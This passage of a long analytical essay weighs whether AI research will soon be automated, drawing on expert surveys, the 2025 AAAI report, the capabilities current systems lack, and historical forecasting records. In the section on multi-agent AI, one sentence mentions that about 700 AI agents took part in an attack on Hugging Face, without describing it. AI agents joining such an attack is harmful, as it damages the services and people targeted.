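Another group gave the 20% median for explosive progress within two years of HLMI, and its median for thirty years was 80%. Its question used a tenfold speed-up as its example. The remaining group estimated the chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions, with medians of 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty.

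In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi, a critic of the survey, thought it obvious that machines able to do everything better than people would speed up technology tenfold, and suspected that many respondents were not thinking clearly. The ten-week project shows how a careful respondent could disagree. Unlimited labor without extra chips could make the project ten times faster only if waiting took up no more than a tenth of the original time. Anyone who believes that labs spend more than a tenth of their time waiting, and that thinking can't replace the experiments, has reason to doubt a tenfold gain from labor alone.

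The critic can reasonably reply that machines with HLMI would also be better than people at designing chips and building chip factories, but the factories would still take time to build. That is one possible explanation for why respondents thought explosive progress unlikely within two years but likely within thirty. The published answers don't show whether the respondents who gave little weight to researchers' effort were the same ones who doubted explosive progress.

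The medians for explosive progress were 20% and 80% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents' dates for HLMI and for automating AI researchers moved much earlier. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about when machines would do their work but not about what would happen next, though medians of round numbers can hide small shifts.

### A limit on the effect, not on the date

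A shortage of computing power gives little direct reason to expect the automation of AI research to come late, because human researchers have to wait for the same experiments to run. Scarce chips could delay the date in one way under the survey's definition, which also requires the machine to be cheaper than a human worker. The shortage would make the machine expensive to run, regardless of how long the queue for experiments is.

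Computing limits can still weaken an argument for an early date. Suppose that full automation is six years of research away at today's speed, and a forecaster expects it within a year because AI assistants will soon make labor ten times faster. If research as a whole also went ten times faster, six years of progress would take about seven months. If computing limits held the speedup to 2.2 times, it would take about two years and nine months, and the forecaster would have to give a later date, though still one much earlier than six years away. A skeptic who accepted this calculation would still have to explain why the remaining research amounts to six years' work rather than two or twenty.

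## The 2025 AAAI survey: 76 percent doubt that scaling will yield general AI

Today's AI methods may lack something essential that nobody has found yet, which is one reason to expect many more years of research. The best-known evidence that researchers believe this is the 2025 AAAI survey, in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI. This result implies that the automation of AI research is far off only if the missing part is a new idea, finding it will take a long time, and nobody can automate AI research without AGI.

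### The panel and its survey

Francesca Rossi, AAAI's president at the time, and her 24 panel members worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025. They held monthly calls, met once for a full day and wrote 17 chapters, on topics from reasoning to geopolitics. Rossi announced the report at AAAI's conference that year (AIhub, 2025). The publisher Naylor also counts 15 additional contributors. Three of them, including at least one from a frontier company, worked on the AGI chapter: Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute, Peter Norvig of Google and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research.

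According to AAAI, 475 people answered its community survey, most of them academics. Just over half of the respondents were in North America, and about a fifth each were in Asia and Europe. Every chapter of AAAI's report includes a short summary of the answers on its topic.

### What the 76% is a percentage of

The scaling result appears on page 66, in the summary for the AGI chapter. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the finding that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The figure combines the two answers, so it doesn't show how many respondents chose each. Some of the other 24% may have given a neutral answer rather than calling success likely.

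Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* gives the result as 76% of 475 respondents, and so does Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. The true base is probably smaller, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI. For ethics and safety, AAAI prints percentages such as 58.75% and 49.38%, which are what 94 and 79 people out of 160 would produce. (A base of 320 would fit too, but even that is only two-thirds of 475.)

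The table shows what 76% would mean if everyone had answered the AGI questions, or if as many people had answered them as answered the questions on reasoning or embodied AI. The last column gives the usual 95% margin of error for a random sample of that size.

| Share answering on AGI | Answers | Doubters | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 475 | 361 | ±4 points |
| 55% | 261 | 198 | ±5 points |
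| 31% | 147 | 112 | ±7 points |

Even with only 147 answers, chance alone could not easily turn a minority into 76%. Self-selection is a bigger problem. Alan Mackworth's chapter on embodied AI includes a warning that the people who answered on that topic had chosen to do so, and the same probably applies to AGI. The topic may have attracted enthusiasts or people annoyed by them, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

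Several outlets also changed what the respondents had doubted. Live Science wrote that their doubts were about scaling up large language models. The Decoder used "language models" in its headline but "existing AI systems" in its article. TechSpot described the method as adding more computing power and data to current models. The survey's phrase, "current AI approaches", is broader because it could also cover robots that learn by trial and error, programs that search for proofs, and combinations of these with language models.

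Anyone who doubts that scaling all current approaches would produce AGI should also doubt that scaling language models alone would. So the misquotation probably doesn't exaggerate how many people doubt language models. But it does suggest that the respondents blamed language models in particular, which they hadn't said.

Other outlets kept the wording but overstated its implications. Futurism quoted the phrase correctly but concluded that scaling is "widely seen as a dead end". A method that can't reach AGI alone may still be a necessary part of whatever does. An AFP report in Fortune (2025) presented the result as the view of most academics in the field, although the respondents had volunteered and a third gave a main affiliation outside academia. The same report includes a similar remark from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, so the doubt was not limited to academics.

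### No dates and no reasons

The published result includes no timeline for AGI, so the doubters may expect another method to produce it by 2030 or not for centuries. AAAI also published no reasons for their doubt with the result, although it collected written comments on at least one other topic, ethics and safety.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticize surveys that ask researchers for forecasts and contrast them with AAAI's, which asked scientists to reflect on their own field. But AAAI's question about whether scaling will succeed also asked for a forecast, given as a word instead of a number. Their own 2024 survey of AI researchers is a better model for finding out what people think. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories. If AAAI had followed its scaling question with "What is missing?", a similar count would have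 shown how many respondents had a specific obstacle in mind.

The other answers about AGI don't show when respondents expect it either, because they are about what respondents want. Given a choice, 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI, which 23% chose. The Decoder adds that 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop, while 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place. A respondent might want public control because they expect AGI within five years. Those who oppose a pause might think AGI is too distant to worry about, or that the research is valuable whenever AGI arrives.

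### Whether the missing part is a new idea

Rossi and Stuart Russell, a panel member at the University of California, Berkeley, have explained their doubts about scaling to reporters. Their views are a reasonable guide to the panel's thinking on AGI, since both also discussed it with other AAAI members in a video posted in December 2025.

Russell told Live Science that the basic problem is that current approaches all train large "feedforward circuits". Information passes through such a circuit in a fixed number of steps and never loops back. Addition shows why that could matter. A short program with a loop can add the digits in one column, carry, move one column to the left and repeat, so it works for numbers of any length. A circuit without loops needs separate parts for each column, so it fails on numbers with more columns than it has parts for.

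Russell argues that circuits must therefore be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, so they need vast amounts of data and still have gaps. As evidence, he points out that ordinary human players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs. This is a bottleneck argument because it implies that a bigger circuit would still fall short.

Russell's argument is strongest for a single pass through a model. Reasoning models spend more time and computing power on each query, writing out intermediate steps and reading them back before they answer. This lets them use the same circuit repeatedly, so a model could add long numbers one column at a time. Developers therefore already have a way around part of the problem, but it may not fully answer Russell's argument, because each step still depends on a circuit that may have gaps.

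Rossi gave Brodsky a different explanation in *Beyond big models*, saying that neural networks recognize statistical patterns without understanding concepts. She said AI should combine them with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules. In one design she describes, a language model generates an answer and a symbolic component checks whether it makes logical sense.

Many respondents seem to agree with her. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what is needed for human-level reasoning, and 24.8% put the share at three-quarters or more. Of the published results on reasoning, this is the closest to a reason for doubting scaling.

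However, researchers have worked on symbolic AI since the 1950s, and engineers already use symbolic programs to verify computer hardware. If symbolic reasoning is what current systems lack, the remaining work may be to combine two existing technologies. Coding systems that run their own programs, read the error messages and try again already do a simple version of what Rossi describes. The AAAI panel lists as an open question whether AGI-level reasoning needs breakthroughs beyond both language models and traditional symbolic methods.

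Whether the 76% thought new ideas were necessary depends on what they took "current AI approaches" to mean. Much of the enthusiasm for scaling came from a 2020 OpenAI paper, which a long-time critic of scaling quotes in an opinion piece for Fortune (2025). The researchers found that performance followed a power law in model size and in the amount of data and computing power used for training. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the model's error by the same proportion. If that proportion were 10%, halving the error would take between six and seven tenfold increases, or about four million times the computing power. So a respondent could accept the law and still think that scaling would become unaffordable long before it produced AGI.

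By the time of the survey, developers were also improving models without enlarging them or their training data. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, gave models tools such as calculators and databases, and let them reason for longer before answering. Developers can expand any of these methods without making the model larger, so "scaling up current AI approaches" no longer described one method.

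A respondent who was thinking only of larger models and more text could answer "very unlikely" and still expect reinforcement learning and longer reasoning to produce AGI. A respondent who counted everything developers were doing as a current approach was expressing a much stronger doubt, which nearly implies that AGI needs a new idea. The summary on page 66 uses the stronger reading, since it describes the result as a sign of doubt about whether current machine learning paradigms are sufficient. The 76% probably includes both kinds of respondent.

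### How long a new idea would take

The panel's best evidence that the missing ideas will take a long time is in its chapter on factuality and trustworthiness. The panel describes improving these as the largest topic in AI research, yet reports that most scientists are pessimistic about a solution in the near future. If the problem that gets the most effort is still unsolved, a problem that nobody has properly defined could take longer. But the panel doesn't say how long the near future is, and a company could automate a good deal of research with a system that sometimes makes false statements, as long as something catches the errors.

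Some ideas have spread quickly. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later. This example makes progress look a little faster than it was, because the transformer built on decades of work on neural networks. The panel is fairly optimistic about machines that act in the physical world, which many people would consider harder than software. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI suggests that researchers may already have "some (or most?) of the building blocks" for human-level performance there, and that there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles.

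In December 2024, while the AAAI panel was at work, the Expert Survey forecast a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. If its respondents doubted scaling about as much as AAAI's did, then researchers as a group gave even odds that any missing ideas would be found within 18 years. That is much later than the companies' targets, but it doesn't suggest that researchers think the field is stuck. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys reached different people and HLMI has a demanding definition.

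Some of the ideas that respondents thought were missing may also have already existed. Henry Kautz, who chaired the chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that most AI researchers underestimate the best systems and that perceptions lag the technology by "about a year or two". If he is right, many respondents were judging systems from 2023. Kautz expected the next gains in trustworthiness to come from teams of AI agents that check each other's facts, which is a new arrangement of existing models.

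### Whether AI research needs AGI

The last premise depends heavily on the definition of AGI, and Rossi told Brodsky that different people mean different things by it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of experts, Field (2025) defined AGI as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists. By that standard, AGI is harder to achieve than the automation of AI research, because a system only as good as a typical AI researcher could take over most of the field's work.

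At the other extreme, Johnson reports that four scholars at the University of California, San Diego, think current language models already count as AGI by reasonable standards. If they are right, AGI arrived before anyone had automated AI research, and we cannot infer what remains to be done from doubts that scaling can produce AGI.

Specialized systems provide some evidence that science doesn't always need AGI. The Decoder reports that the researchers in the AAAI study point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of AI speeding up a particular field. AlphaFold isn't a general intelligence, but it does only one step of the work. People still decide which proteins to study and what to do with the predictions. A system that automated AI research would have to make such decisions too.

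A skeptic can argue that AI research needs an ability that scaling fails to provide, without arguing about AGI. Brodsky writes that current models often struggle to reason about unfamiliar problems. Research involves many such problems, so a system with that weakness might do badly at it. This argument is better than one that depends on AGI because a researcher could test it by giving AI systems research problems unlike those in their training data.

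The skeptic still has to show how much of AI research is unfamiliar in the relevant sense. Many machine learning papers report a variation on a known method and a better score on a known benchmark. An AI system could try thousands of such variations and keep the ones that work, with little need for the missing ability. The skeptic might reply that the papers that changed the field, such as the one that introduced the transformer, did more than vary a known method.

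## The 2025 AAAI report: the capabilities its authors say are missing

The AAAI panel's chapters on reasoning, factuality, agents, evaluation and embodied AI describe several abilities that current systems lack. According to The Decoder, the panel also says that these systems struggle with long-term planning, can't learn continuously, have no structured memory of past episodes, and are weak at causal reasoning and at dealing with the physical world.

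The panel was listing challenges for researchers to work on, and a gap can be a good research topic without delaying the automation of AI research. So for most of these gaps, skeptics still have to explain why the gap would cause a delay. The descriptions are also getting old, and the chapter on agents, for example, dates from late 2024.

### Reasoning without guarantees

Christian Bessiere, Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati, who chaired the chapter on reasoning, separate formal reasoning from plausible reasoning. Formal reasoning follows rules that never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Solvers, the symbolic programs that engineers use to verify computer hardware, reason this way. Language models learn patterns of reasoning from text, so their conclusions are plausible but come with no guarantee. The chairs think guarantees matter most for AI systems that act on their own.

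Roughly 260 people answered the questions on reasoning, and 61.8% of them thought symbolic techniques must make up at least half of a system that reasons at a human level. That is about 160 people, or a third of everyone in the survey. The other 38.2% put the minimum at a quarter or less. Nobody gave a figure in between, so AAAI probably offered a few fixed percentages. "Half" is also unclear, since it could refer to a system's code, its computing time or the number of methods it combines. The result is better evidence of sympathy for symbolic methods than of how much of them a system needs.

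Only 37.4% of the same respondents said a process must guarantee correctness to count as reasoning, while 72.5% said it must be able to provide explanations. Human researchers have no guarantee of correctness either, and most machine learning papers depend on experiments and on arguments that reviewers find convincing.

AI research therefore needs reasoning that is reliable enough for long projects, where small differences in reliability matter a great deal. Suppose a project has 100 steps, the system gets each one wrong 1% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. The project succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the system catches and fixes nine out of ten errors, the probability rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%, even though its reasoning is still not guaranteed to be correct.

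*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites a well-known Apple study in which reasoning models faltered as problems became more complex. The same arithmetic could produce this pattern. A system with a constant 1% error rate per step would complete about 90% of ten-step problems but less than 1% of 500-step problems. Its failure on long problems would look like a hard limit, but cutting the error rate to 0.1% would let it handle problems about ten times as long. To show that present methods can't remove the obstacle, a skeptic would need evidence that the error rate has stopped falling.

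Errors are easiest to catch when a program can check the work. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in a formal language, so a program can verify every step without relying on the model. The lack of guarantees that a model's output is correct has therefore become a much smaller problem in mathematics and some kinds of programming than in research whose results people have to judge.

A second group of academics expects neural and symbolic methods to be hard to combine. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), an American computing research organization, set up a task force that discussed the future of AI research with AAAI Fellows in early 2025. The task force's paper, *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025), explains that a neural network spreads its knowledge across a vast number of connections, while a symbolic program works with separate,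 definite symbols. Researchers have no general method for translating between the two. The difficulty is real, but it mainly affects attempts to merge them into one system. A language model can also write out a problem for a symbolic solver and read the answer, without anyone translating the network's internal states.

### Factual errors

The AAAI report's chapter on factuality defines a factual AI system as one that "refrains from outputting false statements". Language models rebuild facts from fragments spread across the network rather than looking them up in a fixed store, so they can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one.

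AAAI's main evidence is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI made it, though AAAI mistakenly credits Google. In December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half correctly. *Challenges on the Path to AGI* (2026), a personal blog post about AAAI's report, reports that the best models scored below 60% in April 2026 without tools or extended thinking. A blog post is weak evidence, but if the figure is right, recall without tools is still poor.

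However, SimpleQA doesn't measure what AAAI defined, because a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would score zero without making any false statements. The test's makers also chose challenging questions, so the share of wrong answers isn't an error rate for ordinary use.

It is even weaker evidence about AI research, because researchers can look things up. An AI system would make a more serious error if it reported a result it never obtained, since other researchers might build on it. But a separate program could catch this by comparing every number in a paper with the records of the experiments. Errors of interpretation, such as claiming that a result supports a theory when it doesn't, would be harder to catch.

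About 60% of AAAI's respondents on this topic disagreed that factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. Asked which approaches to factuality needed more research, 73% rated new neural network designs as important or very important, and 70% said the same of external fact-checking tools. Many seem to blame the design of current networks, though fact-checking tools would work with those networks. 59% also agreed that trustworthiness as currently formulated is ill-defined, so no observation could show that the problem had been solved.

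### Planning over weeks

AI research requires long-term planning. Someone running a three-month project has to divide up a computing budget, notice when an approach is failing, and keep the original question in mind. The AAAI report's chapter on agents, chaired by Virginia Dignum and Michael Wooldridge, notes that researchers set out 30 years ago to build autonomous systems capable of long-term reasoning and haven't fully succeeded. Jensen and colleagues likewise cite tests that found significant limits in how well language models plan.

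*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (August 2026) describes the same weakness, saying that AI systems often struggle to preserve long-term goals. It attributes this partly to their reliance on next-token prediction, in which a language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece.

Next-token prediction doesn't fully explain why a model might fail at planning. People also type one letter at a time, and they can still plan. If a model writes a plan and rereads it as it works, the plan can influence everything it writes afterwards. The plan may still be bad, or the model may lose track of it among thousands of pages of other text. Neither failure follows from next-token prediction, and developers can work on both without abandoning it.

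METR's time horizon roughly measures planning, because a system can't finish a task that takes a skilled person 40 hours without some kind of plan. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, the rate Participant 1 estimated, it will grow from 40 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work, in eight months. Planning is therefore becoming less of an obstacle on tasks with a clear standard of success. A skeptic could make the argument precise by naming a task length that systems will not reach with present methods.

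### Learning after training

Training a model means adjusting a very large number of internal values called parameters. The textbook Deep Learning with Python explains that these parameters are frozen after training, so using the model doesn't change them.

This is a serious limitation for AI research. An agent that ran 50 experiments last week starts this week with the same parameters. Unless it saved notes, it has no record of the results and may repeat experiments that failed. A PhD student usually becomes much better at their topic over a year, while the agent's model stays the same until its developers retrain it.

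Developers can't simply keep training a model as it works, because new training may damage what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the same parameters support many skills, so a change that improves one can harm another. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists continual learning without such forgetting among the problems that any plausible AGI would have to solve.

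Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis also considers continual learning one of the breakthroughs still needed for AGI, according to a forum post, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*. Academics and company leaders can therefore agree on which capabilities are missing but disagree about how long they will take to develop.

A blog essay, *Continual Learning*, argues that this gap makes it impossible to predict when AGI will arrive. It cites a paper by Hendrycks and colleagues that compares AI systems with human cognitive abilities, and concludes that there has been effectively no progress on long-term memory storage. If that is right, there is no past trend to extend. This is a good objection to extrapolation, but it supports wide uncertainty rather than a late date, since a solution could come next year or in 30 years.

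How long it takes to solve memory depends on what kind of advance it requires. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts advances into routine engineering, breakthroughs comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024, and shifts as large as the transformer. Anyone who expects memory limitations to delay automation should say which kind of advance they think memory needs, and why.

Routine engineering already partly makes up for this limitation. An agent can write down each experiment and read its notes before starting the next one. Notes work well for facts, such as the model size at which a method failed, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as sensing that a result looks wrong. Developers could add some of those skills by training the next model on records of the agents' work, though the improvement would take months. Researchers are also trying to remove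 the limitation itself. *Challenges on the Path to AGI* mentions Google Research's Titans, a design intended to let models update their knowledge as they go.

The ARC-AGI tests provide evidence on a related ability, learning something unfamiliar on the spot. AAAI's chapter on evaluation cites the original test, a set of visual puzzles, as an attempt to measure general capabilities. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on it in July 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games, but the best model at the time scored 0.5%.

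In September 2026, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two set-ups. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses to compare companies' models. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, meaning the material a model can use as it works. The difference probably came largely from better handling of information the model had already received. It doesn't reflect progress over time, because the foundation published both scores on the same day.

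A model can therefore learn the rules of a new game without changing its parameters, if the software around it manages its context well. This weakens the claim that systems with frozen parameters can't adapt, but a game involves much less learning than a research field. A better test would give an agent a series of related research problems over several months and measure whether it improved as much as a new PhD student. Until systems pass a test like that, their lack of lasting memory remains one of the strongest reasons on the list to doubt that AI research will soon be automated.

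### Cause and effect

*AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (2025) argues that language models detect correlations but don't understand cause and effect, and that agents built on them can't work out what would happen if someone made a particular change. The AAAI panel offers an explanation in its chapter on embodied AI: a system that only observes typically learns which things occur together, whereas a system that acts can test what causes what.

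This matters in AI research because published results contain many misleading correlations. Suppose models trained with a new method score five points higher than other models, but the labs that use the method also have more computing power. A system that only reads papers could credit the method with all five points. To measure the method's own effect, it would have to train two models that differ only in the method. It might then find that the method adds one point and the extra computing power adds four.

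An AI agent with access to computers can run that experiment. Researchers in medicine or economics often can't intervene freely, but in much of AI research, intervening means editing a file and starting another training run. So if the agent knows which comparison to make, the explanation is weakest for AI research, the field where the skeptic needs it.

Experiments still use computing power, so an agent that could predict their results would have an advantage. Researchers could test this ability by asking systems to forecast the effect of a change before anyone runs the experiment. The claim that a system "doesn't truly understand" is too vague to test. Jensen and colleagues support their remark about causal reasoning with a 2023 paper, which is too old to show how well 2026 systems do.

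### Learning through a body

The argument that intelligence needs a body has little bearing on research done on computers. AAAI's panel also makes the argument more cautiously than some readers suggest, saying that a body is enough to let a system learn about causes but is "not strictly necessary".

About 147 people answered AAAI's questions on embodied AI, and 75% of them (about 110 people, or 23% of everyone surveyed) agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. *Challenges on the Path to AGI* says that a large share of AI researchers think true intelligence requires a physical body, but the survey didn't include that question. Only 20% of those who answered considered robotics essential even for research on embodied AI.

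Automating some AI research work, such as experiments with robots and repairs to computing hardware, would require machines that can handle objects. People could keep doing this work while AI systems took over the rest.

### Weak methods of evaluation

Poor evaluation is a failing of the research field, so it slows down human researchers too. In AAAI's survey, 75% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that a lack of rigor in evaluating AI systems is impeding AI research progress, 17% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 8% disagreed. AAAI doesn't say how many of the 475 survey respondents answered this question.

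In the same chapter, AAAI also reports that 30% of respondents spent more than 30% of their time on evaluation. By Amdahl's law, such a researcher could work at most 3.3 times as fast even if AI did everything else instantly. A larger speedup would require AI to do the evaluation as well.

They would then need reliable tests, and automation could make unreliable ones more harmful. Suppose an AI system tries many changes to a model, none of which has any effect, and random error in the test typically shifts each change's score by about one point. If the system keeps the highest-scoring change, it will report an improvement that doesn't exist. The table shows the average size of that false improvement, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed.

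| Useless changes tried | Average false improvement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |

Random error can mislead a PhD student who tries ten changes, and it will mislead a system that tries a thousand by about twice as much. The system could retest its best change on new questions, where the false improvement would disappear on average. But this works only if the questions measure something worthwhile and have not leaked into the model's training data. Karen Myers, who chaired the chapter, raises both problems and cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

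Larger models don't automatically lead to better tests, because somebody has to decide what a test should measure. GPT-6 Astra's two scores show how much can depend on such decisions, even in 2026. The model appears to have either solved ARC-AGI-3 or failed more than a third of it, depending on which software counts as part of the system.

Evaluation is therefore probably the most serious obstacle to automating AI research on AAAI's list, though AAAI doesn't present it as a reason to expect automation to come late. It affects every experiment, and there is reason to think faster research alone wouldn't remove it. The argument still needs a clear test of when the obstacle has gone. One possible test is whether the benchmark improvements that AI systems report hold up on tasks that other people choose afterwards.

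### The CCC roundtables

The CCC's paper gives many of the same reasons, but it isn't independent of AAAI's report. The task force held its first roundtables with AAAI Fellows during and shortly after AAAI's 2025 conference, and Rossi took part in at least one discussion. The task force then met other AI researchers in March. Jensen and colleagues say the discussions influenced the paper but that the views in it are their own, so the paper isn't evidence of how many Fellows shared them.

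The paper describes six possible directions for AI research. Three respond to gaps that AAAI also describes:

- Neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, is meant to make systems more reliable.
- Embodied AI is meant to give systems a better grasp of causes and physical objects.
- Multi-agent AI divides difficult problems among specialized agents, such as a planner, a coder and a critic.

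The other three have less to do with missing capabilities. Neuromorphic AI uses hardware that imitates neurons, mainly to save space and power, while quantum AI builds on an emerging technology. Human-centered AI aims to help people and machines work together. Someone who prefers that goal may not want AI research automated, but that preference is not a reason to think it can't be.

Jensen and colleagues chose research directions they considered possible rather than likely, and they gave no dates. They wrote partly to show the value of funding a wide range of research and to correct the impression that "AI is done, except for the scaling." A direction can deserve funding even if automation doesn't depend on it.

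One of the six directions, multi-agent AI, has already become common practice. Jensen and colleagues contrasted it with language models working as single, central systems. A year later, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Developers had created large groups of agents by running many copies of language models, without replacing them with something new.

Jensen and colleagues also give a historical reason to expect another major change in AI research. Symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning each led the field for a time before giving way to a newer approach. They argue that the limits of a successful approach often become clear only later, so researchers may not yet be able to identify those of the current one.

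## The argument from past disappointments

Base-rate caution about AI rests on a record of disappointments going back to the 1950s, when researchers first promised machines with human abilities. It doesn't depend on any particular obstacle, so it still applies when AI systems overcome one. Similarly, a customer can predict that a builder whose last five jobs ran late will probably finish the sixth late too, without knowing what will cause the delay.

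### Hype cycles and AI winters

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT who has worked in AI since 1976, chaired the AAAI report's chapter on hype. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, he writes that AI has gone through several hype cycles since a workshop at Dartmouth in 1956 gave the field its name. In each cycle, expectations rose beyond what the technology could do, then collapsed. Some of these collapses led to an "AI winter", when funding dried up for all of AI or for a part of it, such as neural networks.

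Brooks compares this history to the Hype Cycle, which the business research company Gartner uses to track many technologies. The cycle has five stages: a technology trigger, a peak of inflated expectations, a trough of disillusionment, a slope of enlightenment and a plateau of productivity. In November 2024 Gartner estimated that generative AI had just passed the peak of inflated expectations. UMBC's *AAAI webinar* notice, for a panel that included Brooks, describes 70 years of AI hype as following "predictable patterns".

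The cycle ends with a plateau of productivity, so a technology that follows the whole pattern disappoints people for a while and then works. Someone who accepts the pattern can expect a disappointment after the current excitement, but the stages have no fixed length, so they can't use the pattern to tell whether AI systems will take over AI research in 2030 or 2060.

Brooks, borrowing a comparison, also writes that talking about "AI" in general is like having only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, nuclear submarines and rockets, since almost anything a person says about vehicles is true of only a few of them. This weakens the case for treating failed AI predictions as a single record. Brooks mentions social scientists who studied how to help truck drivers displaced by self-driving trucks, which then didn't arrive on time. Those trucks and a program that runs machine learning experiments are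 both AI, but a delay to one may be little evidence of a delay to the other.

In AAAI's survey, 171 people, about 36% of respondents, answered the questions about how AI is perceived. Of these, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI matches reality. In a separate question, 90% said the mismatch was hindering research, mostly because hype was driving its direction. Respondents were asked in what way the mismatch was hindering research, which invited them to agree that it was.

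Respondents to the first question also weren't asked whether the public expects too much or too little. Brooks takes their answers to mean that the public expects too much, and the support for fact-checking hype suggests he is right about most of them. But a respondent could think the public is too excited about today's chatbots and still expect AI to automate research by 2035.

Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who chaired AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety, write that after the AI winters, other computer scientists came to distrust the field for over-promising, and many machine learning researchers stopped calling their own work "artificial intelligence". The community "learned to be careful and avoid speculating about the future", they write, which left such speculation to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom.

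Academics' predicted dates could be too late for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A researcher who predicts a breakthrough too early may look foolish for years, while few people will remember a prediction that was too late. Conitzer and Russell's chapter also includes a case where caution would have misled people. By 2025 developers were using plain English instructions to guide a leading AI system to sound like a wise and peaceful person, an idea the chapter says most AI researchers would have laughed at five years earlier.

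### Brooks's own predictions

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. In the others, he predicts that it will happen by a given year, or not in his lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050.

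Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that his 2018 predictions had held up pretty well and that he had been a little too optimistic overall, though many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. That summer, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, graded seven more, some before their dates had arrived. Six were predictions that something would happen "no earlier than" a given date, and he counted them all as correct. They include electric cars reaching 30% of US sales (not before 2027) and robots giving elderly people several kinds of physical help (not before 2028). The seventh, that suborbital tourist flights would run more than once a week by 2026, was too optimistic.

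Brooks's record is good compared with that of the enthusiasts of 2018, whose dates have mostly passed. But a "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so it counts as correct even if the event happens 50 years after it. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark them as "not wrong". His record is therefore much better evidence that he can recognize when a date is too early than that he can predict when something will happen.

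The grading also depends on what counts as success. Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo, Google's taxi service, already closely resembles this. Brooks says the cars aren't truly driverless, because remote staff give them instructions when they get stuck and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. People will probably have the same argument about AI research. If a lab has thousands of AI agents and a dozen people who help them when they get stuck, a skeptic could say that the research hasn't been automated yet.

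None of Brooks's predictions is about automating AI research, and his method gives a reason not to apply them to it. Most of the predictions he has graded are about getting machines into streets, homes or space. He says he separately estimated the speeds of new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy, and that people make mistakes by assuming these speeds are all the same.

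Brooks's dates for software were much earlier. In 2018 he expected a laboratory demonstration of a conversational agent with long-term context no earlier than 2023, and expected the field to agree on its "next big thing" between 2023 and 2027. Language models arrived roughly on that schedule, though Brooks says he had no idea they would be the next big thing.

Brooks says he also failed to foresee one fast deployment. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket flew 46 times in its first eight years, and after eight more the total was 582. He calls this a very high growth rate for any complex technology. So even in the physical world, a forecaster who expects the usual delays will sometimes be badly wrong.

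### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use the history of technology more systematically. They published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025 and have since defended it in a series of articles. Their main claim is that AI will transform the economy as electricity did, over decades, because people and organizations take a long time to change.

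Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology* divides the process into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Individuals start using the product, and eventually organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, partly because owners had to rearrange their buildings and their workers' jobs around electric motors.

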